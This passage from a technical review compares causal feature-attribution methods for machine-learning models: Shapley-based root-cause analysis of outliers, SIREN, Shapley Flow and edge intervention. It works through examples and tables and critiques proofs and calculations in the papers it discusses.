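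Sample size also affects accuracy. In simulations with 10 variables and 10,000 patients, Strobl and Lasko's method scored 0.98 out of 1 for ranking each patient's root causes, compared with 0.73 for the best alternative. With 100 variables and only 100 patients, the scores were 0.47 and 0.50. The correct rankings came from the true Shapley values of the noise terms, so the test measures how well the method estimates these values, but not whether they are what doctors need. In data on 258 patients with a liver disease, the method agreed more closely than the alternatives with a ranking based on clinical knowledge, but that ranking contained only age and bilirubin.

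*Score-based Integrated Gradient for Root Cause Explanations of Outliers* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) replaces the Shapley value with integrated gradients. Its method, *SIREN*, learns the score function, the gradient of the log density. It then follows paths from the outlier's noise terms to normal values and adds up how much each term changes the log density. This avoids evaluating many sets of noise terms, but it requires smooth functions, so it can't handle XOR with binary noise.

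The table shows average ranking scores out of 100 for finding one to three injected root causes.

| Test | SIREN | Shapley method for outliers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random graphs with nonlinear equations | 85.0 | 58.6 |
| Delays in a simulated online shop | 92.1 | 92.2 |

The two methods tie on the shop example, where the equations are linear. Nguyen and colleagues say the Shapley method fits linear regressions, so its low score on the random graphs may be partly due to poorly fitted equations.

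The paper also claims that SIREN satisfies efficiency and an "asymmetry" axiom that gives each noise term its contribution in a causal order. Neither proof works as printed. The efficiency proof omits a factor in the definition, and the asymmetry proof shows only that noise terms can have different effects. For the product of two noise terms, a straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives each term a credit of ½, while a fixed order gives 0 to the first term and 1 to the second.

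### Following messages through the graph

Noise terms show where a deviation began, but not how it reached the output. *Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2021) gives credit to the edges of the graph. It compares the row being explained with a background row. Each edge passes the latest value of its source variable to its target, which uses the source's background value until then. An edge can pass a value again after another path updates its source.

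Suppose the background is a call that went through with both devices on version 0, and we explain the dropped call, where the station is on version 1 and the phone is on version 0. We use the equation X2 = X1 XOR N and add N to the graph as a source. Three paths then lead to the model: one directly from the station, one from the station through the phone, and one from N through the phone.

If the station's direct message goes first, the model receives versions 1 and 0, and the output rises from 0 to 1. The station's message to the phone then changes the phone's version to 1, and the output falls back to 0. The message from N then returns the phone's version to 0, and the output rises to 1 again. Shapley Flow averages over the four orders that a depth-first search can produce, in which all the paths from one source follow one another.

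| Order of messages | Station directly | Station through phone | N through phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, through phone, N | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Through phone, direct, N | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| N, direct, through phone | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| N, through phone, direct | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | +1 |

An edge's credit is the sum over the paths that use it. Averaging over all background rows instead of just one reduces the 1 to 0.8, because N is already 1 in a fifth of them. The result matches that of the noise method. It also gives zero credit to the edge from the station to the model, although the model uses that input.

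Edge credits are more informative when two paths have steady, opposite effects. An example is the model f = 2·x2 − x1 with X2 = 0.5·X1 + N2, explained at the row x1 = x2 = 1 against a background of zeros. X1 raises the output by 1 through X2 and lowers it by 1 directly. The noise method and the causes-first order both give X1 a credit of 0, which hides the two effects.

| Edge | Shapley Flow |
|---|---|
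| X1 to X2 | +1 |
| N2 to X2 | +1 |
| X1 to model | −1 |
| X2 to model | +2 |

The credit that enters X2 equals the credit that leaves it. Wang and colleagues call any cut that separates the sources from the output an explanation boundary. The credits on the edges that cross a boundary always add up to the total change, which is 1 here. At the boundary next to the model, the edges carry −1 and 2, the marginal credits of X1 and X2. At the boundary next to the sources, X1's two edges add up to 0 and N2's edge carries 1, which are the noise credits. With interactions, the credits on the edges into the model needn't match the marginal credits, as the dropped call shows.

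Shapley Flow is the only method that satisfies all four of the following axioms. Efficiency must hold at every boundary, linearity is defined as usual, and an edge that never changes the output gets zero credit. The fourth axiom, boundary consistency, requires an edge to get the same credit at every boundary it crosses, which is why the method uses depth-first orders.

Wang and colleagues compare their method with ASV using a model that predicts whether a pavement is slippery. Season affects rain and the sprinkler, and both affect whether the pavement is wet. The model directly uses only the sprinkler and the wetness. ASV gives season all the credit, which they consider misleading because turning off the sprinkler would also change the prediction. But ASV does this only because season determines every other feature in their example. If the sprinkler sometimes ran outside its usual season,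 ASV would credit it with the resulting change in the prediction.

### Intervening on one edge at a time

*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only the graph and the distribution of each feature given its parents, whereas Shapley Flow needs the equations and the noise terms. The method fixes the value that one edge carries without changing the feature's other edges. Any edge into a feature must come before the edges out of it. A feature's credit is the sum of the credit given to its outgoing edges.

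For the linked dropped call, the edge from station to phone must come before the edge from phone to model, which leaves three orders. The average output is 0.2. If only the edge from station to phone carries version 1, the phone usually runs version 1, but the model receives a random station version, so the expected output is 0.5. Also fixing the edge from station to model restores the link between the two, and the expected output returns to 0.2. Fixing the edge from phone to model then raises it to 1. These values give the first row of the table, and we can work out the other rows the same way.

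| Order of edges | Station to phone | Station to model | Phone to model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Station–phone, station–model, phone–model | +0.3 | −0.3 | +0.8 |
| Station–phone, phone–model, station–model | +0.3 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Station–model, station–phone, phone–model | −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Average | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.53 |

The station therefore gets 0.27 and the phone 0.53. The station gets credit because its direct edge can join after the phone's. Sun and colleagues call this property externality and consider its absence ASV's main flaw. The drawback is that the calculation includes impossible calls, in which the phone copied one station version while the model received another.

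Sun and colleagues argue that only their method satisfies externality, efficiency, causality and exogeneity, which means crediting a feature only for its own influence, not for what it inherits. In the linear example above, their method would give the edge from X2 to the model a credit of 1 instead of 2, because the other 1 comes from X1. The credits on all the edges then add up to the total, which they don't in Shapley Flow. In a table, Sun and colleagues also fault Shapley Flow for ignoring the noise of intermediate features, but this problem disappears if the analyst adds the noise terms as sources, as Janzing and colleagues do when they relate Shapley Flow to their own method.

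The paper reports better attributions than the baselines on real and synthetic data. Its worked comparison is less convincing because it uses two wrong expectations. In the example, X1 is uniform between 0 and 1, X2 equals X1 plus another such variable, and the outcome is the larger of X1 and X2, which is always X2. For the row (1, 2), the paper gives X1 a credit of 1.5 and X2 a credit of 0.5, and argues that X1 should get more credit. But the calculation uses an average outcome of 0 instead of 1, and another expectation of 5/4 instead of 7/6. With both corrected, each feature gets ½. The noise method and the causes-first order also give ½ each, whereas causal Shapley values give ¼ to X1 and ¾ to X2.

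Edge intervention does not fully remove the instability that Heskes and colleagues found in ordered attributions. Two independent coins, X1 and X2, each get a credit of 1/4 when there is no edge between them. Adding an edge of zero strength from X1 to X2 changes the credits to 1/6 and 1/3, even though the data haven't changed. This jump is a third of the size of the one under ASV.

### Choosing between orders, noise terms and edges

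An ordered attribution needs the least causal knowledge, so it is the better choice when the analyst knows roughly which features come first but can't justify an equation for each, as in the cancer study. It also suits questions about information that arrives in sequence, such as how much of an EEG recording a detector needs.

Noise terms are better for finding where a process departed from normal if the analyst has a reliable graph and good data on normal operation, as may be the case for a server log or a production line. Their advantage over an order is largest when a cause interacts with the noise of its effect, because using an order credits the whole interaction to the effect. If several equations fit the data, as they do for the phone, the analyst should compute the credits under each and report the range.

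Attributing to edges is worth the extra work when the route of an effect matters. In the admissions example, an auditor could see gender's effect through the choice of department separately from any direct effect on admission. Shapley Flow suits an analyst who has the equations and wants to see both which inputs the model uses and where they came from. An analyst who has only the conditional distributions can use edge intervention instead. Neither method can separate the two routes correctly if department and admission have a hidden common cause.
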